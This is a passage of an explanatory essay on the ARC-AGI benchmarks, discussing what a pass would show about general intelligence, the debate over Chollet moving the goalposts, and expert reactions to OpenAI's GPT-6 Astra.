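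Pfister and Jud propose testing generality directly by putting a system into about ten simulated worlds that it knows nothing about, never the same one twice. It might have to control a robot that builds housing on Mars, or produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. They reject Chollet's view that human abilities are the right standard, partly because human core knowledge could be a handicap in a world with different physics. Success across such worlds would be much better evidence of general ability than success on grids, but Pfister and Jud offer only an outline, and the worlds have yet to be built.

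### What Chollet has said a pass would mean

In 2019, Chollet wrote that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence and allow fair comparisons between machines and people. He said a solver that did as well as people on ARC would have a scope "close to that of human cognition". He called these claims highly speculative and expected progress on ARC to confirm or refute them.

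When o3-preview scored 87.5% in December 2024, Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change, in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced. He also wrote that month that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI", as Pfister and Jud note.

On 6 January 2025, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. In his view, a system that failed it had almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar situations. Passing was evidence of "non-zero fluid intelligence", but it was little guide to how intelligent the system was or how close it came to human intelligence.

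That is a much smaller claim than the one from 2019. Chollet now described a test that only detects whether an ability is present, whereas a test that allows fair comparisons between machines and people should measure how much of the ability each has.

ARC Prize took a similar position on ARC-AGI-3. It said at the launch in March 2026 that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September after testing Astra. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, so ARC Prize does not think they represent the complexity of the real world.

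### Moving the goalposts

To some people, this looks like another case of redefining intelligence after a machine passes a test. The commenter intenex argues that Astra and its harness together must effectively be AGI, in the sense that they have passed the best-known test for it. That conclusion is easy to draw from the test's name, and Chollet changed his emphasis in January 2025, 17 days after o3-preview's result.

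The charge of moving the goalposts is partly fair, since Chollet did reduce his claim about ARC-AGI-1 after a machine had done well on it. But he had already written in his 2019 paper that unintelligent shortcuts would undermine the claim, and brute-force search had exposed such shortcuts in 2020, long before o3. His definition of intelligence has hardly changed, since he still ties it to how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The charge does not apply to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize announced that test's limits before any model had scored even 1% on it.

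Another defence is that ARC could only ever show that a system is not AGI. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, includes the argument that failing to solve ARC-AGI-2 means a system is not AGI, but solving it would not mean that it is.

Taken strictly, this can't be right. If a failure is evidence against general intelligence, a pass must be at least some evidence for it. How much depends on how often a machine without general intelligence would pass. Suppose that one with general intelligence passes 99% of the time:

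```
A machine without general
intelligence passes:               1% of the time      50% of the time

A pass multiplies the odds by            99                   2
A failure divides the odds by            99                  50
```

In the right-hand column, a failure is nearly decisive, while a pass only doubles the odds, for example from 1:20 to 1:10. The failure-only reading is therefore a good approximation when narrow systems can often pass the test. In 2019 Chollet hoped that only a fairly general system could solve ARC. Each narrow solver that did well made that less likely, so he could honestly lower his estimate of how much a pass shows.

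However, the 99% in this example is doubtful. People have general intelligence if anything does, and they often fail. Crowd workers solved about 60% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in two attempts, and fewer than half of the recorded plays of the public ARC-AGI-3 games succeeded. A machine that scored 50% would fail about as often as many people do, so its failures could not show that it lacked general intelligence. A score near zero is stronger evidence, but only if the conditions are fair, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move.

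### Reactions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a slightly more cautious version, that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

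Brockman had evidence besides ARC. OpenAI presented Astra laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and helping to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. These examples are relevant to whether Astra's abilities extend beyond grids, and they cover a wider range of work than any set of puzzles. But a company picks its best examples for a launch, so these don't show how often Astra succeeds at such work.

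OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, points out that OpenAI gave no result for the model on GDPval, its benchmark of such work. That left open whether Astra met the definition. Its later score of about 21% on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it did not.

Others objected to inferring general intelligence from one test. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. He doubts that any single test could cover them all, since the G stands for "general".

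Marcus called Astra's performance impressive and a genuine advance, but not proof of AGI. He expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answers. The Remote Labor Index results are consistent with this expectation. He was disappointed that so little was known about how the system works, which made it hard to predict where it would fail. He described his verdict as very tentative.

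Marcus suggested another test, a list of ten tasks for AI that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no system had yet succeeded at any of them. Because the two had fixed the list in advance, neither could easily be accused of changing the criteria later.

The people who run ARC were more enthusiastic than Marcus. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI. This fits his earlier guess that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year. He changed his forecast because a model had passed, which shows that he treats success on ARC as evidence, as well as failure.

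ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or its successors more capable. Such tests would be a large change from the existing ARC tasks. Ordinary people can do most of those, which is why a machine's failure on them used to be so striking. Few people make original discoveries and nobody can redesign their own brain, so a machine that failed the new tests might still be able to do everything an ordinary person can.
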